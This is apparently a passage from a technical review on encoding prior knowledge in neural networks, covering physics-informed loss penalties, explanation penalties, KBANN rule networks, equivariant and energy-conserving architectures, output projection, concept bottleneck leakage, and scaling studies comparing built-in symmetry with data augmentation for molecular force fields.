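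He and Yuan also tested a more elaborate network for sequences, with a penalty for disagreement between its predictions for overlapping stretches of time. It succeeded in three of five double-precision runs with the penalty and in none without it. So the improvement came from the penalty, which the method's inventors had not tested separately from the architecture. He and Yuan did not test the slope penalty. They used only equations with one space dimension, and even on those, success depended heavily on the random starting weights.

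### Comparison with conventional solvers

Engineers already have good ways of solving these equations, such as finite-difference and finite-element methods, which divide space into small cells and turn the differential equation into a large set of algebraic equations. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) recommended that researchers compare their networks with the most efficient such method for each problem, and attributed weak comparisons partly to a bias towards publishing positive results.

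Several recent papers report the comparison. *CS-PIKAN* (2026) solved a two-dimensional Poisson equation, which describes steady states such as temperatures that have stopped changing. *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) simulated vibrations in a solid. *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026) trained one network for a family of materials under load.

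| Problem | Conventional solver | Network training | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation | 0.04 s | 163 s | – |
| Elastic waves, 100 time steps | 20.5 s | 4.5 to 10.9 hours | 219 s |
| Loaded material, each new case | 0.47 s | 6.2 minutes | 0.0025 s |

On the Poisson equation, the conventional solver was also more than three times as accurate as the network. On elastic waves, the network took longer than the solver even after training, although computing only the final state took it 1.9 seconds. The network for loaded materials is 188 times faster per case, but once training time is included, it saves time only after about 800 cases. An engineer trying a million designs would save several days.

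Even with better training, PINNs remain slower than conventional solvers on single problems. *Beyond PINNs* (2026) developed better neural and hybrid solvers and still found finite elements considerably faster. In *Overcoming the Limits of Finite Difference Method* (2026), a PINN had lower error than finite differences on heat diffusion, by a factor of 2.72 in one dimension but only 1.04 in three, and finite differences were four to five orders of magnitude faster. *Newton-PINet* (2026), which is trained in advance on a family of equations, solved a new case in 0.1 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for a conventional solver. Its stated goal is to solve many related problems quickly, and it does not claim to replace conventional solvers for a single problem.

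The penalty helps more when measurements are few and the equation is known. Katsuba, Rudenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed neural networks in the small-data regime*, reconstructed a temperature field from scattered readings and predicted how it would change later. With 20 readings, their best PINN explained 99.4 per cent of the variation in the later temperatures, while Gaussian-process regression, a standard method that assumes a smooth curve, explained 26.7 per cent on average. From 100 readings onwards, Gaussian-process regression predicted the later temperatures slightly better. For water displacing oil in uneven rock, where a sharp front moves through it, the PINNs kept their advantage up to 1,000 readings.

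The standard method received neither the equation nor the boundary conditions, so this comparison shows how much that knowledge helps but gives little evidence about how well PINNs work as solvers. The PINNs also took far longer to fit.

Another use is to search for solutions that conventional simulation can hardly reach. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for solutions of fluid equations whose gradients become infinite only from perfectly tuned starting conditions. A simulation that steps forward in time drifts away from such a solution after the slightest error. Their networks found new ones, and on a simplified one-dimensional fluid model the largest residual was around 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of double precision. The researchers made no claim about speed. Besides the penalty, they relied on an architecture with symmetries and the behaviour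 at infinity built in.

### Penalties on a model's reasons

A model can give the right answers for reasons that an expert knows to be wrong. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the penalty on the reasons. An expert marks the input features that should not matter, setting A_nd to 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and to 0 otherwise. The added term is

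λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²,

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k. The derivative measures how sensitive the model's output is to a feature, so the penalty grows when the model responds to something the expert has marked.

Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ always equal the correct answer y in the training data. Starting from zero, gradient descent fits the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights at 0.5. If x₂ later becomes 0 while x₁ and y are 1, the model predicts 0.5. Penalising sensitivity to x₂ gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which makes the prediction correct. Because the penalty only selects among weights that fit the training data equally well, any positive penalty strength λ gives the same result.

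A 2017 experiment used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network relied on the square and did badly in testing. Marking the corners as irrelevant and penalising the network for using them largely corrected this. When no expert was available, the researchers trained a series of models, penalising each for using the features that earlier ones had relied on, and left people to choose among them.

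Later work applied the idea using other measures of importance and more realistic data. In 2020 Rieger, Singh and colleagues penalised a skin-cancer classifier for using the coloured patches that appeared in many photographs of harmless lesions but in none of cancers. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) treats this as part of a wider practice in which developers inspect a model's explanations, notice a fault and feed the correction back into training.

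The method depends on how well it measures the network's reasons for a prediction. Beckh and colleagues point out that such measures show which parts of the input mattered but not why, and that there is usually no ground truth to check them against. A slope also describes only the effect of small changes around one input. A network can have zero slope with respect to the forbidden feature at every training example and still respond strongly to a large change in that feature, just as a PINN can satisfy its equation at every sampled point and violate it in between.

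## Encoding knowledge in the architecture

Unlike a penalty in the loss, a rule built into the architecture can hold even for inputs that nobody sampled, because the architecture determines how the network computes every output. Training can still change the rule if it is stored in the weights, but not if it follows from how the network combines them.

### Rules as starting weights

KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, is a method from the early 1990s that turns an expert's if-then rules into a network and then trains it on examples. Every conclusion in the rules becomes a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. A logistic function then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give a weight of 4 to each condition that must be true and −4 to each that must be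 false. If P conditions must be true, the constant is −4(P − ½). The rule "A and B and not C implies D" therefore becomes

input to D = 4A + 4B − 4C − 6.

The unit's total input is +2 when A and B are true and C is false, and at most −2 otherwise. The logistic function turns +2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and another unit switches on when any of them does. If the rules shared a single unit, a few conditions from one rule and a few from another could together switch it on when neither rule is satisfied.

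KBANN also adds inputs that the rules don't mention and links with weights close to zero, so that the network can learn relations the expert missed. Before training, the network's outputs are already close to 0 or 1. This makes mistakes hard to correct under the usual squared error, because the logistic function is nearly flat near those values and a unit with the wrong output hardly changes. Towell and Shavlik used a logarithmic error instead, which keeps the correction large.

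They tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA just before the start of a gene. The rules, taken from the biological literature, required exact patterns at two binding sites and a suitable twist in the DNA. They were so strict that they matched none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training on 80 examples, the network misclassified 7.5 per cent of new sequences. Its error was about 20 points lower than an ordinary network's with few examples, and about 4 points lower with the full training set. On a second DNA task with far more data, its error ended up 2 points higher than the ordinary network's. The layout alone didn't produce the advantage, since a network with the same layout and random weights did no better than an ordinary one.

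Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned the trained network back into rules. For each unit, their procedure groups links with similar weights and replaces each weight with the group's average. It then deletes groups that never affect whether the unit switches on, and retrains only the biases. Suppose a unit has four links with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1, and needs a total above 11 to switch on. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong links give 12.2. The weak links never make a difference, so the procedure deletes them, and the rule becomes "at least two of the three strongly weighted conditions are true".

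The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99 per cent of the training examples for promoters and 93 per cent for the second task, but they reproduced only 10 and 31 per cent of the network's mistakes, respectively. The revised promoter rules accepted partial matches at the binding sites and dropped the requirement about the DNA's twist. A method that edits rules directly, without a network, also dropped that requirement, so the change probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of KBANN.

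KBANN guarantees that the network agrees with the rules only before training. According to Dash and colleagues, it could also only refine the rules it was given, and later systems added units during training to construct new ones.

### Weight sharing

In a dense layer, every output has a separate weight for every input. A dense map from one 32 × 32 image to another therefore needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Small patterns such as edges involve neighbouring pixels, so in a convolutional layer each output depends only on the 3 × 3 patch around its position. This brings the number of weights down to 8,836. Using the same filter at every position then leaves nine:

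y(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b), with a and b running from −1 to 1.

Training can change the filter's nine numbers, but it can't give one part of the image different weights from another. As a result, shifting the input shifts the output. In one dimension, the filter (1, 2, 1) turns the row 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 10, 5, 0, 0, 0. If the 5 moves one place to the right, the output also moves one place to the right.

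The guarantee covers the convolution but not every other operation in the network. Many networks keep only every second value after the convolution to save computation. The first output then becomes 0, 10, 0, 0 and the shifted one becomes 0, 5, 5, 0, which is not a shifted copy of the first. This kind of sampling artefact underlies Wilson's comparison with vision transformers.

### Equivariant layers

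The same idea works for rotations, reflections and reordering. A layer f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in the chosen set and every input x,

f(gx) = g f(x).

If two layers both have this property, so does the network that applies one after the other:

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)).

We can repeat the step for any number of layers. If the last layer is invariant, the final answer is invariant. The proof holds for any values of the weights, so apart from rounding error, the symmetry is exact before, during and after training.

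A single layer that is not equivariant makes the whole network lose its equivariance. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), which a quarter turn then rotates to (0, 1). Applying the quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU does not change, so the order affects the result. Equivariant networks can avoid this problem by multiplying each vector by a number that depends only on its length, because rotation does not change length.

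Much of this work concerns molecules, whose energy is invariant under rotation while the forces on their atoms are equivariant. A simple equivariant layer predicts the force on atom i as

Fᵢ = Σⱼ φ(dᵢⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where r stands for an atom's position, dᵢⱼ for the distance between two atoms and φ for any function the network learns. Rotating the molecule leaves the distances alone and turns every difference rᵢ − rⱼ, so the sum turns as well.

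In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) compared an unconstrained network with three equivariant designs. One works with distances and angles, another passes vectors between atoms, and the third uses higher-order tensors, which can describe finer directional patterns. The unconstrained network needed about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each atom. The equivariant designs needed more, and equivariant networks often use graphics processors less efficiently. However, the accuracy of the three designs improved faster than the unconstrained network's as computing power grew.

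### Forces from a learned energy

Some physical laws are not symmetries of the input. The forces between atoms conserve energy, which means that they do no net work around a closed path. To build this in, engineers train the network to predict only the energy V and compute the force on each atom as its negative gradient:

Fᵢ = −∂V/∂rᵢ.

If a network learns an energy V and the forces are computed as its negative gradient, the work they do along any path is V at the start minus V at the end. This is zero when the path returns to its starting point, so the forces can't create energy from nothing, even if the learned energy is wrong.

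Predicting the forces directly takes less computation, but even a small error can then accumulate. For example, a particle of unit mass on a spring might have the true force (−x, −y), while a model predicts (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x). The error is 1 per cent of the force. On a circle of radius one, the error always pushes the particle along its direction of motion and does 2π × 0.01 = 0.063 units of work per lap. The particle's total energy is 1, so its energy grows by about 6 per cent on every lap.

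Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, studied simulations of liquid water. They measured how far forces are from being conservative on a scale from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. The spring example scores 0.01 on this scale. The direct-force network they had trained on water scored 0.004, and ORB, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this dataset, scored 0.015.

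In a simulation that should have kept its energy constant, water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with a network that predicts forces directly. With ORB, it heated up about ten times faster. The direct-force network's predictions were also about 30 per cent less accurate than those of the same architecture with forces derived from the energy.

A thermostat in a simulation is an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. When Bigi and colleagues applied a strong thermostat to each atom separately, it controlled the heating but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the time saved by predicting forces directly. A gentler thermostat that acts on the atoms' total kinetic energy kept the average temperature within 1 per cent of its target. But with ORB, the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms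 70 degrees too cold.

Data augmentation and loss penalties are poor substitutes for building energy conservation into the architecture. Augmentation requires a transformation of the input, which energy conservation doesn't provide. A penalty is possible in principle, but computing it exactly can take 3N evaluations for N atoms, or 3,000 for 1,000 atoms.

Computing the gradient typically makes predictions two to three times slower. Bigi and colleagues avoided most of this slowdown with a network that predicts forces both directly and from the gradient. Their simulation used the direct forces at most steps and corrected them with the gradient-derived forces at every eighth step. It ran about 20 per cent slower than a simulation using only direct forces and gave practically the same results as a fully conservative one.

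### Correcting the output

Direct predictions have a second flaw, which is easier to fix. The forces within an isolated molecule must add up to zero, but a network that predicts each one separately may return, say, 3, 1 and −1 for three atoms on a line. Subtracting the average from each gives 2, 0 and −2. Bigi and colleagues similarly corrected the total force and total torque in every prediction.

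The correction is an example of projection, which replaces an output with the nearest one that obeys the rule. Suppose a network recommends doses of two drugs whose sum must not exceed 5. If it returns (3, 4), the sum is 2 too high. The shortest way back to the limit is to reduce both doses equally, which gives (2, 3). For any limit of the form a·y ≤ b, the projection is

y − a × max(0, a·y − b)/(a·a),

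where a·y is the sum of the outputs weighted by the numbers in a. In the example, a is (1, 1) and b is 5, so the formula subtracts (7 − 5)/2 = 1 from each dose.

This final step makes the limit a hard constraint, so the output obeys it for any input, however badly the network is trained. The output can still be wrong. If the correct doses were (1, 4), for example, (2, 3) would be wrong, though closer than (3, 4). Projection onto a limit of this form never moves an output farther from a correct answer that obeys the limit.

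Engineers can add the projection after training or include it from the start, but including it from the start means gradient descent loses some information. Raw doses of (3, 4) and (4, 5) both become (2, 3), so the loss doesn't reflect how far the network overshot. Enforcing several limits at once usually requires solving a small optimisation problem for every prediction. The rule must also be a condition that the computer can check on the output, such as "do not exceed 5" rather than "do not harm the patient".

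### Concept bottlenecks

Experts can also name the intermediate quantities that a decision should rest on. A concept bottleneck model for birds first predicts attributes such as wing colour, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. The bird dataset that researchers often use labels each picture with 112 attributes and one of 200 species. The two stages can train separately, or together on a loss of the form

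λ × error on the concepts + error on the final answer.

A user can see which attributes the model has detected and correct any that are wrong, which should improve the final answer. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

The architecture guarantees that the final answer depends only on the concept units, but not that these units contain only what their names suggest. Suppose the unit for black wings outputs 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for another when the bird has black wings, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it doesn't. With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit is right about the wings every time, but the second stage can still tell the species from the exact value. This problem is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to recognise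 men.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with the score

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ the unit's output and y the final answer. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the two bird species are equally common and both have black wings half the time, true wing colour reveals nothing about the species. The unit's output reveals everything, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score measures what the units reveal about each other.

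Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both scored 100 per cent on the concepts and on the final answer. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the model with λ at 0.1 did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, but the other fell 67 points short because it had relied on details of the predicted values that the true ones lack. Raising λ reduced leakage without eliminating it, and very high values interfered with learning the task.

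In synthetic tests, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of leakage estimates depends on which classifier produces them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, each trained once. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept units scored about 0.1. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A score near zero can therefore mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer.

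One remedy is to train the two stages separately and round every concept to 0 or 1, so that the second stage can't use extra information carried in the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as a makeshift way to pursue a more general aim, which is for each unit to hold all the information about its concept and nothing else. The paper's method encourages this with a penalty.

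Removing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy if the experts' list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, kept only 22 concepts from the bird dataset. A model trained in separate stages to limit leakage identified species with 47.6 per cent accuracy. A model with 500 additional units that had no assigned meaning reached 73.3 per cent and predicted the concepts about as accurately.

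Additional units normally make interventions useless, because the second stage learns to ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding to the loss the error on the final answer when every concept has its true value. Training then favors a second stage that uses the concepts and additional units that supply what the concepts lack. For each species, the five most important inputs to the second stage included on average 4.3 of the five most important in the low-leakage model. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0. Two low-leakage models with different random starting weights shared 4.5.

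Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and the result shows that an accurate model can respond sensibly to corrections. But the 26 extra points of accuracy come from information that nobody has named. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a biopsy report but also encodes hidden information about whether the cancer has spread. Separate units would stop a doctor's correction to one concept from accidentally changing the hidden information, but the doctor still couldn't see it. If every prediction has to rest on named concepts alone, the rounded version is safer, even at 47.6 per cent accuracy.

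### The price of structure

Structural rules, unlike augmentation and penalties, often need their own components. For example, a network equivariant to rotations does not help when the relevant symmetry is a change of scale. Experts also have to state their knowledge in a form that fits the structure. KBANN accepted only rules without variables or loops, so it could not express the general rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A radiologist who recognises a malignant tumour at a glance may be unable to state that knowledge as a rule, a symmetry or a complete list of concepts.

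If a hard constraint encodes wrong knowledge, the network cannot correct it by training on more data. Some drug molecules come in left- and right-handed forms with different effects on the body. The distances between atoms are the same in both forms, so a network that receives only those distances must make the same prediction for both, however many measurements show that they differ.

Training can change KBANN's rules, but it may not undo the harm caused by errors in them. When Towell and Shavlik reversed 30 per cent of the conditions in the promoter rules, the trained network did worse than an ordinary one. Irrelevant conditions did much less harm, and KBANN kept its advantage even with one added for every two real ones.

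In an artificial task, Towell and Shavlik started from the rule that exactly two of six features must be present and corrupted it in 15 ways, for example by swapping a required feature for an irrelevant one. In seven cases, the network built from the corrupted rule got stuck during training and could not fit even its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the task from 47 per cent of the possible examples.

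## Data, loss and architecture compared on problems with a known symmetry

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods with enough computing power eventually overtake systems that rely on built-in human knowledge. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply, known as the "Bittersweet Lesson", that physics is different because symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world rather than rules of thumb.

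AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers weak support for Sutton's view. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, count AlphaFold 2, from 2021, among the networks with physical knowledge built into the architecture. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped equivariance. According to Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, AlphaFold 3's developers found that equivariance brought no benefit and used data augmentation instead. The two versions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about equivariance in general.

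Building in symmetry might also help even when data are unlimited. Training narrows down a set of possible functions, and an equivariant network starts from a much smaller set, which contains only functions that obey the symmetry, so it may need fewer steps to find a good one.

Experiments can test this because the error of large networks often follows a power law,

error = F / C^γ,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and γ is the scaling exponent. If building in a symmetry only lowers F, the equivariant network keeps the same relative advantage at every scale. If it raises γ, the advantage keeps growing. Sutton's argument suggests that the unconstrained network should have the higher γ and eventually overtake.

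### Two transformers and colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues trained networks to predict how solid objects fall and collide. Each simulated scene contains 3 to 10 objects with surfaces made of small triangles. The network receives the positions of all the triangles at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct positions in the same way.

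Both networks were transformers, in which each element of the input, here a triangle, can use information from every other element. One was standard, while the other represented positions, directions and rotations as groups of 16 numbers that transform along with the scene, which made every layer equivariant.

Both networks had some knowledge built in: their outputs didn't depend on the order in which the triangles were listed, and they moved each object as a rigid whole. The comparison therefore concerns only the spatial symmetry, and isolates it better than most studies do.

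For each budget between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, Brehmer and colleagues tried several combinations of network size and training length. The best results followed these curves:

- standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the error of the other network at every compute budget. According to the fitted curves, its advantage falls from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. The curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, but that is too far beyond the tested range to count as a prediction. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents also overlap, so the relative advantage may well be constant.

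With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its error. However, networks with the same theoretical operation count differed by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. This could cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage until somebody writes better software.

A separate experiment fixed training compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different training examples by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's lead over the standard one grew as the number of examples fell. Data augmentation closed this gap when data were so scarce that training ran for thousands of epochs, or passes through the data. When there were enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still led.

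Part of that advantage may come from a convenient notation for mechanics rather than from symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the groups of 16 numbers can express free flight and falling very compactly, whereas collisions need many ordinary numbers in both networks. This would fit their finding that, with ten times the compute, the standard transformer should roughly double in size and train on five times as much data, while the equivariant one should grow almost fivefold and train on only twice as much.

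### Four networks and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reached a stronger conclusion with the unconstrained network and three equivariant designs introduced in the section on architecture. They trained all four to predict energies and forces for 34 million electrically neutral molecules (about 920 million atoms) from Open Molecules 2025, a large collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. Each network trained on each molecule once, and the largest versions used all the memory of one graphics processor.

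| Network | Geometric information it processes | Exponent γ | Error after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | × 0.72 | × 132 |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | × 0.67 | × 55 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | × 0.56 | × 15 |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | × 0.40 | × 5.6 |

Increasing compute a thousandfold reduces the unconstrained network's error to 38 per cent of its original value and eSEN's to 6 per cent. The equivariant networks also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared training time on identical hardware, a measure that Brehmer and colleagues did not use in their main comparison.

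A higher exponent doesn't guarantee a lower error at every scale. On the fitted curves, eSEN is worse than GemNet-OC below about 10¹⁶ operations. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, makes the same point about small datasets. It adds that equivariant networks can need careful tuning, and that the main cost of a project is often the time people spend developing and debugging.

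### How much of the difference is symmetry?

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The unconstrained network's exponent is 0.142, only 0.031 below EGNN's, so most of the range in the table lies between networks that share the same symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also raised the order of the tensors in eSEN from 2 to 4, which increased its exponent even though eSEN is equivariant at either order. These results are good evidence that richer geometric representations improve scaling, but much weaker evidence that the symmetry constraint itself does so.

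The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a message-passing network, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours, because ordinary transformers became unstable when scaled up. With the number of parameters fixed, the message-passing network got worse as they added layers, whereas the equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. The exponent of 0.142 therefore describes this network, not unconstrained networks in general.

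Exponents also depend on the data. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained an invariant, an equivariant and an unconstrained network on between 10,000 and 1.16 million atomic structures, and chose the structures in ten different ways. For a single architecture, the exponent for the amount of data varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on how the structures were chosen. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study, the same kind of exponent ranged from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.75 for eSEN, a factor of 2.4. Their networks all used the same molecules, so the ranking is fair for those molecules, but the exponents aren't fixed properties of the architectures.

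Keane and colleagues found that the ranking of the two networks sometimes reversed even on small datasets, where built-in symmetry is supposed to help most. The equivariant network normally beat the invariant one, but it did worse with 10,000 structures spread evenly over chemical compositions.

A cleaner test would compare the right symmetry with a wrong one. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) proposes an equally constrained control network whose symmetry group is the same size but doesn't match the problem. If the control did equally well, the benefit would come from having fewer functions to choose from, not from knowing the problem's symmetry. Neither Brehmer and colleagues nor Ngo and Ravanbakhsh included such a control.

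### The same symmetry through the data and the loss

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through its loss. For each molecule, they drew five random rotations and added the average prediction error on the rotated copies to the loss. The network processed six versions of every molecule, so training took six times as much compute. The exponent for compute did not change, because the network made slightly better use of additional data but its error fell more slowly with additional parameters, and these effects cancelled out. Since 6^0.142 is 1.29, the fitted curve implies an error about 29 per cent higher than without the added term for the same compute.

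This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems because, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out, the added term is data augmentation. When training makes a single pass through 34 million molecules, the extra computation might as well go to new molecules. A penalty in the stricter sense would compare the outputs f(gx) and g f(x) for a molecule x and a rotation g. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did try a penalty on the response to very small rotations, but couldn't get training to run stably.

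Augmentation was more useful when data were scarce. When trained for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of the molecules, the unconstrained network without augmentation eventually overfitted and stopped following its power law. With augmentation, its exponent returned to about 0.14, as it would if each epoch contained new molecules. eSEN kept its higher exponent, so its lead continued to grow. Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation could close the gap when data were scarce, but they tested this at only one compute budget, which cannot reveal a difference in exponents.

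Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, tested a penalty that does more than repeat the prediction task. Their method, TransIP, trains an ordinary transformer with the additional term

‖ h(gm) − T(g, h(m)) ‖²,

where h(m) is the network's internal representation of a molecule m. T is a small second network that learns how this representation should change when the molecule rotates. The term requires no correct answers. A representation that ignored the molecule would also make it zero, but the prediction errors, which stay in the loss, would then be large.

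Elhag and colleagues compared this with the same transformer trained on randomly rotated molecules. With 1 million molecules and 14 million parameters, TransIP's average force error was 255 meV/Å (a unit of force common in atomic modelling), against 600 with augmentation. With 4 million molecules, the gap was much smaller for networks of that size but larger for bigger ones:

| Parameters | Force error with augmentation | Force error with TransIP |
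|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 |

The augmented network got worse as it grew, which suggests that training was going badly but doesn't show that augmentation has reached a limit. Elhag and colleagues had little computing time and used a short, fixed training budget for this comparison. Their results show that the penalty speeds up early learning, but not whether augmentation would catch up with longer training. In the smallest network, augmentation had nearly caught up on energies, with an error of 23.5 compared with 22.3 for TransIP.

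After 80 epochs, the largest TransIP network had a force error of 14.7. A medium-sized eSEN trained on the same 4 million molecules had less than half that error, at 6.8. TransIP processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for a small eSEN. So a network that learns the symmetry can run faster, but the best equivariant networks in this comparison predicted forces more accurately.

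### Larger unconstrained networks

Results from 2026 seem to weaken the case for building in rotational symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a network with no built-in rotational symmetry that passes messages between atoms and processes each atom's neighbourhood with a transformer. A version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924 for identifying stable materials on the Matbench Discovery benchmark, almost the same as eSEN's 0.925. It also had the lowest error of the five leading open models on a test of atomic vibrations.

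On a separate collection of molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET trained for three times as many epochs, which Bigi and colleagues attribute to the need to learn the symmetry. Each epoch took less compute, so they estimate that the two models used about the same total. Kreiman and colleagues also report that a transformer without physical priors reached competitive accuracy at matched compute.

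eSEN had the highest exponent in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study, so PET's results show that a better unconstrained design can match it at a realistic scale. They don't show which of the two would improve faster with further compute, because a comparison of finished models gives no slopes.

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, did vary the scale. Their transformer, AllScAIP, has to learn rotational symmetry from data, but it can receive extra inputs that describe angles and distances. They trained it with and without these inputs on 4 million and on 102 million molecules. The table shows energy and force errors for the versions with 85 million parameters and for a medium-sized eSEN. A software bug inflated the energy errors of all the networks, so those errors are useful only for comparing the networks with each other.

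| Network | Energy, 4 million | Energy, 102 million | Force, 4 million | Force, 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 1.32 | 0.84 | 6.78 | 4.76 |
| AllScAIP with angles and distances | 1.16 | 0.67 | 6.88 | 5.10 |
| AllScAIP without them | 1.25 | 0.64 | 7.55 | 5.23 |

Leaving out the angles and distances raised the force error by 10 per cent on the smaller dataset. On the larger one, it raised the force error by only 3 per cent and slightly improved the energy predictions. Qu and colleagues conclude that large networks with enough data can learn such geometric features. But in a smaller version of the network, with 35 million parameters, leaving them out raised the force error by 9 per cent on both datasets. So more data did not make the built-in features unnecessary unless the network was also large enough.

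The comparison with eSEN partly supports both sides of the dispute. Increasing the number of molecules 25-fold widened AllScAIP's lead on energies from 12 to 20 per cent and eSEN's lead on forces from about 1 to 7 per cent. AllScAIP also differs from eSEN in letting every atom exchange information with every other. Removing this ability did more harm than removing the angles and distances, even on the larger dataset. AllScAIP's lead on energies may therefore come more from this ability than from the lack of a symmetry constraint.

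On present evidence, builders of large molecular models can leave out rotational symmetry without a clear loss of accuracy. But there is no sign that building it in holds a network back, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. The advantage of a higher exponent is also uncertain, because the evidence for it comes mainly from one study with a weak unconstrained network.

### Which symmetries a network can learn

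Even the unconstrained networks have some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues explain this by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a network would have to be trained on. They assume the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre).

- **Mirror inversion** needs only 2 versions.
- **Rotation** needs about 20,000. An atom that matters can be up to 4 Å from the centre, and a sphere of that radius has an area of 4π × 4² = 201 Å², or about 20,000 patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å.
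- **Shifts in space** need about a million, even in a crystal that repeats every 10 Å. For an isolated molecule, which could be anywhere, the number has no limit.
- **Reordering** 30 neighbouring atoms needs 30!, or about 3 × 10³².

These figures are rough, but they differ by enough to support the conclusion. A network can learn rotational symmetry from data, particularly because a large dataset contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. It can't practically learn from data that the order of the atoms doesn't matter, but an architecture can treat them as an unordered set with almost no drawback. AllScAIP also has energy conservation built in, because it computes forces from the energy.

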